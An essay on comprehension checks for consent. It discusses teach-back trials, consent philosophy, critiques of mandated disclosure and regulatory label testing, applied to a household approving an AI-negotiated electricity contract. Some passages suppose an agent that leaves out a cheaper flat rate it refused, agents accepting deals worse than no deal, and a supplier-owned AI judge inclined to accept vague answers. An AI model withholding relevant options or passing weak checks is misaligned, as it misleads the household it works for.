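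The largest trial that supporters of a check with no pass mark can cite required participants to pass teach-back before proceeding, which also complicates their case.

Patients didn't seem to mind repeating the information back. Of those who did so, 90% strongly agreed that they were satisfied with the consent process, compared with 87% of the others. The one clear difference was that 80% strongly agreed that they had received the right amount of information about alternatives to surgery, compared with 69% of the others. That was one of seven comparisons, so it may be due to chance. If the effect is real, it would be useful for a household that doesn't know its agent turned down a flat rate.

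Smaller trials have found larger gains. Seely, Higgs and colleagues (2022), in *The “teach-back” method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, had medical students play surgeons and 34 volunteers play patients considering gallbladder surgery. Both groups of volunteers heard the same script. In one group, the students then asked only whether the volunteers had any questions. In the other, the students gave a framing statement, asked the volunteers to explain what they had heard, corrected any mistakes and had them explain it again. On ten true/false questions, the teach-back group averaged 8.35 and the other group 7.38 (p = 0.048). Only five volunteers knew that changes in bowel habits are common after the operation, and all five were in the teach-back group.

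The trial can't show whether understanding the risks better would change anyone's decision, because the researchers had told every volunteer to say yes when asked for consent.

A 2009 trial by Bennett and colleagues is harder for supporters of teach-back to explain. It divided 99 patients awaiting spinal injections into three groups. The first group had to repeat 12 key points back to the physician without error before consent was complete, and scored 7.4 out of 10 on a later questionnaire. The second had ordinary consent and scored 5.5. The third had ordinary consent and also looked at diagrams of the 12 points, and scored 7.3.

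So a better explanation without a check did about as well as teach-back. This fits the idea that misunderstanding is mostly the explainer's fault, but it also suggests a supplier could get most of teach-back's benefit by improving its summary. The trial was small and had a high risk of bias. Also, no one can use diagrams to identify which patients are still confused.

### What it costs, and how often doctors do it

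Three trials of spoken checks found that consent took an average of 2.3, 2.6 and 21 minutes longer. The 2.6-minute figure comes from Fink and colleagues, and the 21-minute figure almost certainly comes from a Finnish trial by Kesänen and colleagues (2016) of 100 patients awaiting spinal surgery. The intervention group took a knowledge test, received a corrected copy and then had a phone call with a nurse, who fitted the explanation to what they already knew. On admission to hospital, they scored 21.6 out of 27, against 15.4 for patients who had only the routine teaching. The simulated gallbladder consultations ran 2.45 minutes longer with teach-back.

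Two or three extra minutes doesn't seem long, and the doctors in Fink's trial found it acceptable. But doctors rarely use teach-back unprompted. *Perception Versus Reality* (Feinberg, Ogrodnick and colleagues, 2019) studied 16 residents, qualified doctors still in training, at two outpatient clinics near Atlanta. The residents rated teach-back as highly important, and the researchers estimated that they believed they were using it 60% of the time. Recordings of 80 visits contained two uses, or 2.5%.

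The 60% is approximate because the questionnaire offered only "never", "some", "many" and "all" as answers. Even so, "many" is far more than two visits in 80, and these doctors knew they were being taped.

The researchers then gave a one-hour training session with videos, discussion and sample phrases. Residents used teach-back in 41 of the next 78 recorded visits (53%), and the visits were not significantly longer. Six of the 16 residents still never used it. The residents' wording also improved. Before the session, one had asked, "Can you tell me again what I just told you?", which puts the burden on the patient. Afterwards, residents were more likely to say that they had covered a lot and wanted to be sure the patient understood.

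All but two patients in the second round answered correctly, and those two gave no account and said something like "I'm good". Feinberg and colleagues note that the residents therefore never had to deal with a patient who had misunderstood. That result is suspicious. In *Training Family Medicine Residents in Effective Communication Skills*, a resident who had taken a similar course reported that patients got it wrong "a good number of times" and mostly got it right after a second explanation. The Atlanta patients may have had simpler instructions to remember. Or the residents may have accepted any summary that sounded about right, in which case the check tested very little.

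Training doesn't always change what doctors do, either. *Improving Patient Health Literacy During Telehealth Visits Through Remote Teach-Back Methods Training* describes a small pilot in which nine of 12 residents asked a simulated patient to explain things in their own words. None of the eight residents who answered a survey after the training said they did this in most of their real remote visits. A review by Seely and colleagues cites a 2021 survey in which 17% of internal medicine residents said they routinely asked patients to teach back.

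### When the listener is a machine

In Fink and colleagues' trial, software made sure that somebody asked the question, and a doctor judged the answer. An AI explainer would do both jobs. The first is easy for it, since it isn't hurrying to see another patient and won't forget. Researchers have been studying machines as explainers since at least 2009, when Bickmore, Pfeifer and Paasche-Orlow published a paper on using computer agents to explain medical documents to patients with low health literacy, meaning patients who struggle to find and use health information.

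Later programs could check understanding as well. In a study of 288 kidney transplant candidates, Gordon and colleagues (2017) tested a tablet app about a type of donor kidney that carries extra risk. The app put test questions between its chapters. A wrong answer brought up more information on that point, and users had to answer correctly to go on. They spent an average of 47 minutes on the app. Immediately afterwards, they scored 20.7 out of 31 on a test, compared with 13.9 for people who had only the usual education. At a later test, the gap had shrunk to 3.2 points.

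That is decent evidence that software can explain a difficult choice and correct people's mistakes about it. But the app only had to compare answers with a key. In teach-back, approvers explain the terms in their own words, and the software has to judge whether they understand them. People made that judgment in all the teach-back trials described above, so the results are little evidence of how well a language model would do it.

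Such a judge could make mistakes with the electricity contract. A lenient one might accept "We can get out for $12" because it uses the right figure and sounds much like the right answer. An approver could also give a flawless account of the summary without understanding it, by reading it aloud from the screen. A judge looking for the words "$12 a month" might correct someone who says "it'd be about $170 if we left next spring," and leave them doubting a fee they had understood very well.

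A judge can also spoil the check by helping too much. If it responds to a vague account with "So you mean $12 for each month that's left?", the approver only has to say yes, which tests understanding no better than an accept button. Human explainers do this too: many of the residents in the telehealth pilot kept asking yes-or-no questions during their practice sessions. A supplier that owns the judge would also have a reason to let it accept vague accounts.

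An invented example shows how much the judge's accuracy matters. Suppose 1,000 approvers explain the exit fee and 300 get it wrong. If the judge misses 10% of the mistaken explanations and wrongly corrects 5% of the good ones, it accepts 695 explanations on the first round, of which 30, or about 4%, are mistaken. If it misses 40% of the mistaken explanations and still wrongly corrects 5% of the good ones, it accepts 785, of which 120, or about 15%, are mistaken.

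Those 120 people are arguably worse off than if nobody had checked, because they explained the fee incorrectly, heard that they got it right, and so have little reason to look at it again. A poor quiz can also wrongly reassure people who guess correctly, but in teach-back the explainer has heard the mistake and approved it.

A developer could measure these error rates before any household relied on the system. It could collect a few hundred accounts of the contract, some with known mistakes and others that are correct but clumsily worded or written in a second language, and count how many the judge gets wrong in each group. Hospitals can rarely test their doctors' listening this way. An independent reviewer could also search the transcripts later for mistakes the judge accepted, much as Feinberg and colleagues did with their recordings.

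The system doesn't have to rely on judgement alone. An open question is good at bringing out things nobody thought to ask about, such as the household's plan to move. Once the topic has come up, the explainer can ask for a figure, and an answer such as $72 is either right or wrong. For the electricity contract, the explainer could first ask the approver to explain the terms in their own words, then ask for one calculation on each costly term they described vaguely or left out.

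An approver may still be unable to describe the terms correctly after three or four explanations. If the check tests the explanation, the system should try a different approach, such as a worked bill from the household's own records, or bring in a person who can explain the terms better. It should also flag the summary as not working. But if the check has no pass mark, the approver can accept the contract at any point, even while still misunderstanding the exit fee.

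## The case against making approval depend on understanding

One argument for a required test is that a household hasn't really authorised the electricity contract it accepts if it misunderstands the exit fee. Some philosophers of consent disagree, because they think people can validly agree to something without understanding everything they had a right to hear about it. If they are right, a failed quiz doesn't make the household's approval invalid. Two law professors make the more practical objection that people face too many decisions, and care too little about most of them, for the law to protect them by giving them information. If so, the quiz may waste the household's time.

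### How little a person may need to understand

Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, start from the poor comprehension scores in medical research. In a 2001 survey they cite, 29% of US cancer patients in trials wrongly agreed that the trial treatment was already proven to be the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure. On what they call the standard view, consent is valid only if people understand everything researchers have a duty to tell them. If so, researchers have been experimenting on large numbers of people without valid consent, which ought to have caused an outcry, but research has carried on much as before.

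Even experts hesitate to apply the standard view. Beskow and Weinfurt (2019) had a panel agree on the facts that people must understand before they give samples to a biobank, a store of biological material for research. A third of potential participants still did not understand all of these facts after reviewing them and retaking a test. When the panel members learned this, many wavered, and for several of the facts, more than 30% were unwilling to exclude people who had not understood. Beskow and Weinfurt suggested that understanding might be an ethical aspiration rather than a requirement, according to *Informed Consent: A Matter of Aspiration Since 1966 (At Least)*, a post on the site Bioethics Today. The panel's reluctance is weak evidence on its own, since people who work in research have reasons to avoid losing volunteers.

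The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan had drawn the same distinction in *The Lancet* in 2003. In a later version, *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?* (2007), he finds three mistakes in the standard view. It treats an aspiration as a minimum standard, makes researchers wholly responsible for what participants understand, and would force many ethical studies to stop. He thinks participants need to know what it means to consent and roughly what will happen to them, for example that they will have injections. Researchers must take reasonable steps to explain the rest, but they needn't make sure everyone understands it.

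Sreenivasan applied this only to trials that an ethics committee has approved, that are past the first stage of safety testing, and whose likely benefits to the participant outweigh the risks. The committee has already protected the interests of anyone who joins such a trial without understanding it. Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, replies that almost no trials fit this description. Even a trial that compares two standard treatments usually adds blood draws, scans or biopsies, which carry some risk and don't benefit the patient. In the few studies that add nothing, patients who believe they are simply receiving care haven't misunderstood anything.

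Bromwich still thinks Sreenivasan was right to separate what researchers must disclose from what participants must understand. She and Millum defend the separation by comparing two trials. In the first, a researcher knows that a drug has risks A and B, discloses both and warns that there may be others. In the second, the researcher also knows about risk C but does not disclose it. Both participants understand the same things, but only the first participant's consent is valid, so the difference must come from what the researchers did.

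Millum and Bromwich conclude that disclosure exists to stop one person from controlling another's decision by hiding facts. Someone who asks for consent must disclose information that she knows, has reason to think is relevant to the decision, and judges the other person would reasonably expect to hear. She must also explain it in a way the other person can follow. For example, explaining the risks in English to someone who speaks only Spanish controls what that person learns just as much as not mentioning the risks.

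The list of things that the person consenting must actually understand is much shorter:

1. that someone is asking for their consent
2. how to give or refuse it
3. what they are consenting to

Millum and Bromwich argue that a person who doesn't understand what they are being asked to allow isn't consenting at all. A patient who mishears a request to draw blood as a question about the traffic, and says yes, hasn't consented to the blood draw. But people can agree to an act without knowing its risks or purpose. For example, you can let someone use your car for an hour without knowing why they need it.

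Sreenivasan also asked why anyone should treat consent given without understanding differently from refusal without understanding, which everyone accepts as valid. Bromwich answers that someone who refuses without understanding may miss out on a benefit, but nobody has done anything to them that needed their permission. That supports letting the household reject the contract without a test, as the gate described earlier does.

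### The short list applied to the electricity contract

The household must know how to refuse, and that pressing "accept" commits it to the contract and doesn't just save the offer for later. The third item on the list is harder, because contracts differ from medical procedures on this point.

Millum and Bromwich argue that consent matters because it changes what people may do to one another, and that the person consenting needs to understand that change. A patient who agrees to a blood test permits a nurse to put a needle in their arm. A bruise is a risk of that act, so the patient could validly consent without knowing about it. But a contract consists almost entirely of new duties. In the electricity contract, the charge of 40 cents for each kWh above 300, the exit fee and the renewal are all part of what the household agrees to, rather than risks of agreeing. Read strictly, the short list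 would therefore require the approver to understand all four terms.

It would not require the approver to know about the flat rate the agent refused, or how the contract compares with others on the market. It would remove only one of the five questions in the gate described earlier, the one about the flat rate. The philosophers' argument therefore exempts an approver from much less of a comprehension check than it does a patient.

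On a looser reading, approval would cover more. Millum and Bromwich stress that people agree to what a request communicates in its context. A patient who agrees to a blood draw has agreed to lose a small amount from an arm, so a nurse who took two pints would not have permission. Similarly, an approver might agree to "a normal two-year electricity contract at about 24 cents". This would cover the terms anyone would expect in such a contract, and the approver would need to understand only the surprising ones. Someone would have to decide which terms are surprising, and a $168 charge for leaving after month 10 probably counts.

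Bromwich's example from outside medicine doesn't settle which reading is right. She says she can sell you her laptop without understanding what you plan to do with it or whether the sale is a good deal for her. That is true, but she would normally know the price.

Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), argues that the short list leaves out too much, and intends the argument to hold outside medicine. In one case, mortar fire has trapped a refugee in a shelter. A medic could pull the refugee out at once, with a 50% risk of paralysis, or wait for engineers who could do it safely, with a 10% risk that the shelter collapses first. The medic and the refugee share no language. The medic gestures an offer to move the refugee, who gives a thumbs-up.

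The refugee knows what the medic is proposing to do, and the medic has explained as much as anyone could. Dougherty still considers the consent invalid, because the refugee doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or the option of waiting. On this view, people must understand the major risks and benefits and the main alternatives, but not the minor details. For the household, that would include the exit fee of up to $288, the option of keeping its current contract and, if the supplier is still willing to offer it, the flat rate.

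Dougherty does let people choose to remain ignorant of some things. Someone who decides not to read terms of reasonable length is responsible for their own ignorance. A person who tries to understand a risk and fails can sometimes accept it anyway, if they know roughly how likely and how bad it is. For the two-step price, one sentence might be enough: "If you used 600 kWh every month, this contract would cost $576 more over two years than the flat rate I turned down." An approver could accept that without being able to work out a bill.

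Sreenivasan has since taken the argument further, in a lecture that the philosopher Roger Crisp summarised on an Oxford ethics blog. Many jurisdictions allow people who join randomised trials to waive disclosure, and some people have sensible reasons to do so, such as avoiding a lot of information they consider irrelevant. If respect for autonomy allows them to refuse the information, Sreenivasan argues, it can't also require them to understand it. He adds that making people receive the information as a condition of joining the trial violates their autonomy. Making approval of the electricity contract depend on understanding would likewise force an approver who would rather not study the tariff to choose between studying it and going without the contract.

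Crisp notes that someone with a different conception of autonomy could reject this conclusion. A defender of required comprehension checks could also accept it and ask only that people know what they are waiving. The check could then be a single question about the most the contract could cost the household.

### From a doctor to a supplier

Millum and Bromwich accept that valid consent can still be a poor decision. In their example, Billy is considering a trial of an experimental brain implant for epilepsy. He stares out of the window during the explanation, barely skims the form and asks nothing. He knows that surgeons will open his skull and put something inside, so his consent may well be valid, but Millum and Bromwich think it would be wrong to enrol him. Researchers plausibly have a professional duty to help people make decisions that suit their own values, and the duty grows with the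 stakes. Because of cases like Billy's, Millum and Bromwich think researchers should sometimes test understanding.

In medicine, other people make up for what the patient doesn't understand. A committee has reviewed the trial, and the doctor has a duty to look out for the patient. The electricity supplier has no such duty to a customer as inattentive as Billy. It wants the sale, and nobody has checked in advance that the contract is good for such customers.

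The duty to disclose also narrows, because it covers only what the other person would reasonably expect to be told. Few customers expect a supplier to mention that a rival is cheaper.

The philosophical argument carries over from medicine only in part. It supports the view that a poorly understood contract can bind the household, which is roughly how the law already treats such contracts, but it gives no reason to think the household will be all right. Sreenivasan could defend ignorant consent because the committee's review had already protected the participant, and an approver dealing with a supplier has no equivalent protection.

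The household's own agent is the nearest equivalent to the doctor. It meets Millum and Bromwich's three conditions for a duty to disclose, because it knows about the flat rate, it has reason to think the household would care, and the household would expect to hear about it. A human adviser who stayed silent in that position would be controlling the household's decision in the way they object to. But their account concerns whoever receives consent, which here is the supplier, and the supplier may not know what the agent left out. They would probably reply that whoever provides the agent should have a duty to report such things. That would help, but the household can't safely rely on such a duty until it exists.

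A check can also add to the supplier's obligations. On Dougherty's account, someone who has taken all reasonable steps to explain, and innocently believes the explanation worked, has done their duty. Someone who knows that the other person tried to understand and failed will often have to explain further. A failed quiz gives the supplier that knowledge. The result could also help a household that later tried to undo the contract for mistake. A supplier that tests its customers and ignores the results may therefore be worse off than one that never tests them, which gives suppliers a reason not to test.

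### Why people do not read what the law makes firms tell them

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) makes the practical objection. It criticizes laws that require a business or professional to give people standard information before they decide something. Ben-Shahar and Schneider searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred such requirements, including some for pawnshops, dog breeders and agents selling electricity.

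They argue that disclosure works only if a long series of unlikely things all happen. Lawmakers have to choose the right information, firms have to present it faithfully, and customers have to read, understand and use it. Simplifying the text addresses what they call the overload problem, which is too much information in one disclosure, but does nothing about the accumulation problem, which is too many disclosures.

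*The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, a 2015 essay by Ben-Shahar and Schneider in The Regulatory Review, uses the US mortgage as its example. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, designed a simpler loan form that did well in laboratory tests. But borrowers receive it at closing with at least 49 other forms, in a stack that can easily exceed 100 pages. Even if every form were equally good, nobody could read them all. Ben-Shahar and Schneider compare people's attention to a common pasture that every lawmaker uses without considering the others.

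*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014), the best-known study of whether people read contract terms, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, found that making a software licence more prominent had little effect on how many people read it, and that reading it did not seem to change whether they bought the software. PC Pitstop offered a reward in its licence to anyone who read that section and got in touch. Four months passed before a user claimed the $1,000, according to *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*.

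These figures also undermine a common defence of unread contracts, which Bakos and colleagues call the "informed minority" hypothesis in their 2009 draft. The hypothesis is that a few careful buyers protect everyone, because competing sellers keep their terms fair to avoid losing them. One or two readers in 1,000 are probably too few to do that. Contracts that AI agents negotiate household by household would weaken the hypothesis further, because your neighbour's careful reading doesn't help you if your exit fee is different from theirs.

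Software licences are a favourable case for the critics, however, because the stakes are usually small and the text is long and dull. A household might well read four lines about two years of electricity bills. *Defending Disclosure*, a reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider's later book, argues that they overreach and ignore many situations in which disclosure seems to work. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider had already narrowed their claim. They don't deny that information can help people decide, only that requiring firms to hand out standard, pre-packaged information does.

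### Do checks have the same problem?

Evidence that people leave documents unopened is a poor argument against comprehension checks, because people can't skip a required check and still get the deal, as they can with a licence agreement. In teach-back, the explainer also responds to what each person got wrong, which a pre-packaged document can't do. Bakos and colleagues conclude that people stay uninformed because of the effort of reading and comprehending the terms, since opening them takes almost no effort. A check at least deals with comprehension.

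A much better objection is that checks would accumulate. Unlike a licence that nobody opens, a check takes up attention. If each of the 50 forms at a mortgage closing came with a two-minute check, the borrower would be there for an extra hour and 40 minutes. Each regulator would have a good reason to add its own check, just as each now has a good reason to add its own form. Checks can work only if they are rare, and the history of disclosure suggests that lawmakers would not keep them rare.

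Ben-Shahar and Schneider could also say that forcing people to answer questions can't make them care about the terms. An approver who only wants cheaper electricity will look for the quickest way to pass, perhaps by copying the figures from the summary or asking another AI system for the answers. Marotta-Wurgler found that reading the terms made no apparent difference to buying, which suggests that some people would pass the check and then do what they were going to do anyway.

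A defender of checks could answer that a household has shown some interest in a deal if it asks to approve the deal itself instead of leaving the decision to its agent. This is a fair reply when the household made that choice. But if the provider adds an approval step to every deal to protect itself, the step is no evidence of what the household cares about.

### Protecting people who do not understand

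Ben-Shahar and Schneider refuse to name a general replacement for disclosure. In the 2015 essay, they say that abandoning something that doesn't work loses nothing, and that lawmakers should ask which problems need regulation and find a remedy for each. They do see a role for intermediaries, who digest complicated information and advise people who can't do so themselves. They consider intermediaries much better than mandated disclosure where reliable ones are available.

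An AI agent that negotiates contracts is an intermediary of this kind, and it can read every term of every offer. Ben-Shahar and Schneider might well advise a household to get a good agent rather than study the terms itself. That advice depends on the agent being reliable, and the agents in Sajja and Zimmermann's simulations sometimes accepted contracts that were worse than no deal.

Other protections, such as fair default terms, could limit the damage when an approver misunderstands the terms and the agent has done a poor job. Suppose the law capped exit fees on household electricity contracts at $50. An approver who thinks that leaving costs $12 in total would then lose at most $38 by the mistake, compared with $156 if they leave after month 10 under the agreed terms. The law could also cancel any renewal that the customer hasn't approved. However, the cap would prevent some households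 from accepting a high exit fee in return for a lower price, which they would gladly do.

Another protection is to make the agent's provider liable if the agent accepts a contract that is worse, judged by the household's past bills, than one it refused. For a household that uses 500 kWh a month, the compensation would come to $288 over the full contract. The provider can avoid this error more easily than the household can, because software can instantly check both offers against a year of bills. But the household could claim the money only if it found out about the refused offer. A provider facing such claims might also have its agent avoid unusual deals, including good ones.

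The law could also require the provider to be loyal, so that the household had something like the protection Billy's doctor gives him. A loyal provider could not take a commission from the supplier or hide the flat rate. But somebody would still have to ask the household what it wants, because last year's bills don't show that the family may move in ten months.

Legal protections therefore work best against terms that would be bad for nearly anyone, such as an exit fee that no customer would notice until too late. They help less when the right choice depends on the household's own plans. If a household keeps the final decision because it knows those plans, a short conversation about the exit fee could help it much more than a cap or a claim for compensation.

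Millum and Bromwich's argument also implies a duty for whoever writes the summary. Researchers already know a good deal about which explanations fail, and Millum and Bromwich think that anyone who keeps using one of these when a better one is available risks the kind of control that makes consent invalid. By the same reasoning, a supplier that knew most customers read "exit fee: $12" as the whole cost of leaving would run that risk if it kept those words when clearer ones were available. The supplier can learn how customers read the summary by testing it on other people first, without quizzing this household.

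## The case for testing explanations on samples of people

Some people would test a summary on others before it is used, and make whoever wrote it fix the faults that the test reveals. They agree with defenders of quizzes that understanding matters. Medicine regulators have long worked this way with labels and leaflets, and the law professor Lauren Willis, in *Performance-Based Consumer Law* (2015), proposed something similar for consumer contracts in general.

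### How Willis's proposal would work

Willis thinks regulators should set a target for what customers understand and let firms decide how to reach it, whether with a cartoon, a quiz or a simpler product. This is like limiting a factory's emissions instead of telling its owners which scrubber to install. She thinks too many consumer laws dictate the method. For example, firms must disclose a fee in a certain form, but nobody checks whether customers know about it. Her proposal is a response to the critics of mandated disclosure, who offer no general replacement for disclosure.

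Willis's main example is the overdraft fee on a bank account. At least 80% of the customers who pay the fee would have to know that it exists, and how much it is, when they decide to make the payment that triggers it. Auditors would question a random sample of customers who had just paid the fee. The bank would cover the cost, but a regulator would assign the auditors at random so that they didn't depend on the goodwill of the firms they were judging. She also considers testing only the most vulnerable customers, since others will probably understand anything these customers understand.

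The questions could test bare facts or a deeper grasp of how the product will work out for the customer. Willis thinks even testing bare facts could be powerful. During the US mortgage bubble, many borrowers with adjustable payments didn't know that the payments would change, or by how much, and two simple questions would have shown this. Customers would need to know only what affects them. Someone who carries a credit card balance and shops only in their own country needs to know the interest rate, but not the fee for foreign purchases.

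Willis is open to thresholds other than 80%. A regulator could instead require firms to match the market median, or whatever level of understanding the regulator's own wording achieves in a laboratory. Either threshold might be very low. In one laboratory test, only about 40% of people could use the US regulators' model privacy notice to compare two banks correctly. Existing thresholds can be hard to justify too. Willis notes that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, has rejected a non-prescription drug when 24% of buyers wrongly judged it suitable for them and accepted another when 5% did, without explaining either number.

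A firm that missed its target might face an investigation, a fine or an order to repay the fees. The strictest version would stop the firm from enforcing a term in any contract signed before it had shown that enough customers understood that term. If most of the electricity supplier's customers misread the exit fee, the supplier couldn't charge it to anyone, including customers who had understood it. James Grimmelmann, reviewing the article for the journal Jotwell, called refusing to enforce misunderstood terms the most elegant remedy.

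A target of this kind is hard to reach. In the 1970s, the US Federal Trade Commission accused the maker of Hawaiian Punch of misleading people about how much fruit juice the drink contained. The company agreed to keep educating consumers until one of three groups knew that it was less than 20% juice: 67% of all fruit-drink consumers, 80% of prospective customers or 95% of recent buyers. Ten years later it had met only the 67% target, and about 70% of recent buyers knew the drink was less than 20% juice. Willis points out that the company had little reason to hurry. A firm that lost money every month until it reached its target might well do better.

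Sometimes a small change in wording is enough. Willis describes an experiment with an advertisement for windows that promised savings of "up to 47%" on heating bills. People understood it the same way as an advertisement that promised 47% outright, and about half of each group thought that at least half of buyers could expect savings of about 47%. A disclaimer in small type with the true average, 25%, made no difference. Dropping the "up to" claim would cost the firm only the sales it made by misleading people. The same goes for rewriting "exit fee: $12" in the summary of the electricity contract.

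Willis left the details of her scheme to later work and suggested trying it first in settlements with firms that had misled people. She then developed this narrower version, which Public Citizen describes in *Lauren Willis Article on Ordering Firms to Eradicate Their Own Fraud*. A firm that had confused its customers would have to reduce the confusion to a set level by a set date and pay for independent audits to prove it had done so. King (2023) recalls in *Consumer confusion audits and performance-based regulation* that she, Willis and Manoj Hastak assessed whether such audits were feasible for Australia's securities regulator in 2018.

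### How regulators test medicine labels and leaflets

Before a company can sell some drugs without a prescription in the United States, the FDA requires it to test whether ordinary people understand the label. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010), recommends that the company list in advance the messages that matter most for safety and set a target percentage of participants who should understand each one. There is no standard percentage, and each target depends on how much harm a misunderstanding could do.

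People answer the questions by applying the label to a case, with the label in front of them. In one of the FDA's examples, Jennifer's son is 8 years old and weighs 52 pounds, and the reader has to say how many teaspoons of the drug to give him. When a question has only two answers, such as whether a pregnant woman may take the drug, the interviewer should also ask why, because half of those who guess will be right. The FDA wants the sample to include enough people with low literacy for companies to report their results separately. It also wants companies to record wrong answers word for word, so they can work out which part of the label to change.

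The European Union requires companies to consult patients about the leaflet that comes with a medicine. The European Commission's guideline, which Kosovo's medicines agency hosts as *KMAG 19 Readability* (2025), describes one acceptable test. An interviewer meets at least 20 people individually, for no more than 45 minutes each, and asks 12 to 15 questions. People must find the relevant passage, explain it in their own words and say what they would do. The interviewer should reassure them that the document is being tested, not them.

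A leaflet passes if 90% of participants can find each piece of information and 90% of those who find it understand it. That comes to 81% of all participants, which the Commission treats as 16 people out of 20. Every question has to reach 16, so a very clear section on storage can't make up for a badly explained overdose warning. The Commission also forbids companies from writing trivial questions to make sure they pass.

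Sixteen correct answers out of 20 is weak evidence about readers in general. If only 70% of all readers could answer a question, a sample of 20 would still produce 16 or more correct answers about 24% of the time. To account for this, the FDA counts a study as a success only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, is above the target. With a target of 80%, everyone in a sample of 20 would have to answer correctly, while 172 correct answers (86%) would be enough in a sample of 200.

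British financial regulation is less specific. Since 2023, the Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty has required firms to test their communications with retail customers before using them, where appropriate, and to monitor afterwards how well they work. The duty sets no percentage, so each firm chooses its own questions and pass mark and must be ready to defend them. It covers financial firms, so it would apply to a lender's regulated loan but not to a household electricity contract.

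Passing these tests doesn't guarantee that people will act correctly. The FDA warns that comprehension results don't predict how consumers will use a drug, and it often has companies study actual use separately. Willis argues, as reproduced in Public Citizen's *Lauren Willis Article on the CFPB and Consumer Comprehension*, that however well a disclosure does in a laboratory experiment, firms will get around it once "studies end and marketing begins". She would therefore question real customers after they have bought something. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had started to test disclosures in the field by 2015, but only on a trial basis, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Quest for Consumer Comprehension* (2015).

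### Three versions of one consent form

A recent randomised trial shows how much difference wording alone can make. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) started with a 21-page form that the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb had used in a trial of a stroke-prevention drug. They cut it to 14 pages by removing repetition and using simpler words and shorter sentences, even after adding risk tables and a timeline of clinic visits. A specialist firm then edited it further. The researchers also made a three-page version based on a summary template that the FDA proposed in 2024.

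The study recruited 334 US adults from an online panel, with extra places for people with less education and people from racial and ethnic minorities. Each person read one of the three forms, chosen at random, and imagined being a patient thinking of joining the trial. Everyone then answered the same 14 questions without being able to look back at the form.

| | Long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
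| Pages | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| US school grade needed to read it | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| People who read it | 103 | 107 | 124 |
| Average score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Could name the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Understood randomisation | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Found the form too long | 39.8% | 12.1% | 16.1% |

The medium form did better than the long one (p < 0.001) and the short one (p = 0.006). The difference between the long and short forms could be due to chance (p = 0.62). The short form was the easiest to read, so simple words weren't enough by themselves. It may have left out too much, since 14.5% of its readers wanted more information about the study's procedures, compared with 2.9% of those who read the long form. An agent's one-line summary of a contract could fail for the same reason.

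Scores were 13.6 percentage points higher with the medium form than with the long one, a difference of nearly two questions out of 14. In the trial by Fink and colleagues, repeating the information back to their doctor raised surgical patients' scores by only 3.2 points. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different questions and different kinds of people, but it suggests that someone with a bad summary should rewrite it before building a quiz around it.

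The medium form differed from the long one in length, vocabulary, layout and graphics, so the trial can't show which change helped. Participants weren't deciding whether to join a real study, and they couldn't talk to a researcher, who might have cleared up many of the mistakes. The trial also covered only one form, and Emanuel and colleagues did not register their plans in advance.

On two of the most important questions, even the best form fell short of the European standard for leaflets, which is 16 out of 20, or 80%. About 68% of readers could name the drug's most common risk, and 74% understood randomisation. The comparison is slightly unfair to the form, because people taking a leaflet test have the leaflet in their hands. Still, the average of 79.3% doesn't show that nearly a third of readers couldn't name the most common risk.

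### Testing what an agent writes

The company that provides the household's agent could test its summary in a similar way. Suppose it shows 200 people a summary that includes the line "exit fee: $12" and asks what it would cost to leave after month 10. Only 90 give the correct answer, $168. The company changes the line to "$12 for each month left, up to $288" and tests the new summary on 200 other people. This time 176 answer correctly, which would pass a rule like the FDA's with a target of 80%.

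The provider should base its questions on the contract and choose them before it sees the summary. If the summary doesn't mention the automatic renewal, questions based on the summary won't either, and readers could score full marks without knowing that the contract renews.

It is less clear who should bear the consequences of failure. In Willis's examples, the firm that misleads customers also profits from the fee. In the electricity contract, the supplier collects the exit fee, but the household's own agent wrote the summary. Refusing to enforce the fee would punish the supplier for the agent's bad explanation. It would make more sense to fine the agent's provider or make it compensate the household, unless the supplier wrote the summary.

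The most serious objection is that an agent writes a new summary for each deal, whereas a leaflet stays the same for every patient. The offer might expire before a panel had finished testing the household's summary, and the result would be of little use for the next household's contract.

Defenders of sample testing can reply that a provider should test the system that writes the summaries. It could take 200 contracts of the kind its agent negotiates, have the system summarise each one, and test a different reader on each summary. A program would work out the right answers from the contracts, not the summaries. If at least 172 readers answered correctly, the provider would have decent evidence that the system's summaries usually work, including untested ones.

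Testing many summaries matters more than having many readers for each, because readers of a confusing summary tend to get it wrong together. Suppose the provider gave 10 summaries to 20 readers each, and the correlation between two readers of the same summary was 0.3. The variance of the average score would be 1 + 19 × 0.3, or 6.7, times what it would be with independent answers, so the 200 answers would give an estimate only about as precise as 30 independent ones.

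A system could do well overall and still explain one type of term badly every time. For example, if 8 of the 200 contracts raise the price on renewal and nobody who reads those summaries notices, the system still passes if 177 of the other 192 readers answer correctly. The British rules for leaflets are meant to prevent this. Under the *User Testing Policy on Patient Information Leaflets for Parallel Importers*, each question must meet the standard individually, and companies may not pool the results. The equivalent for an agent would be to test each costly type of term separately. Testing five types with 200 readers each would take 1,000 readers, which a provider with many thousands of customers could probably afford.

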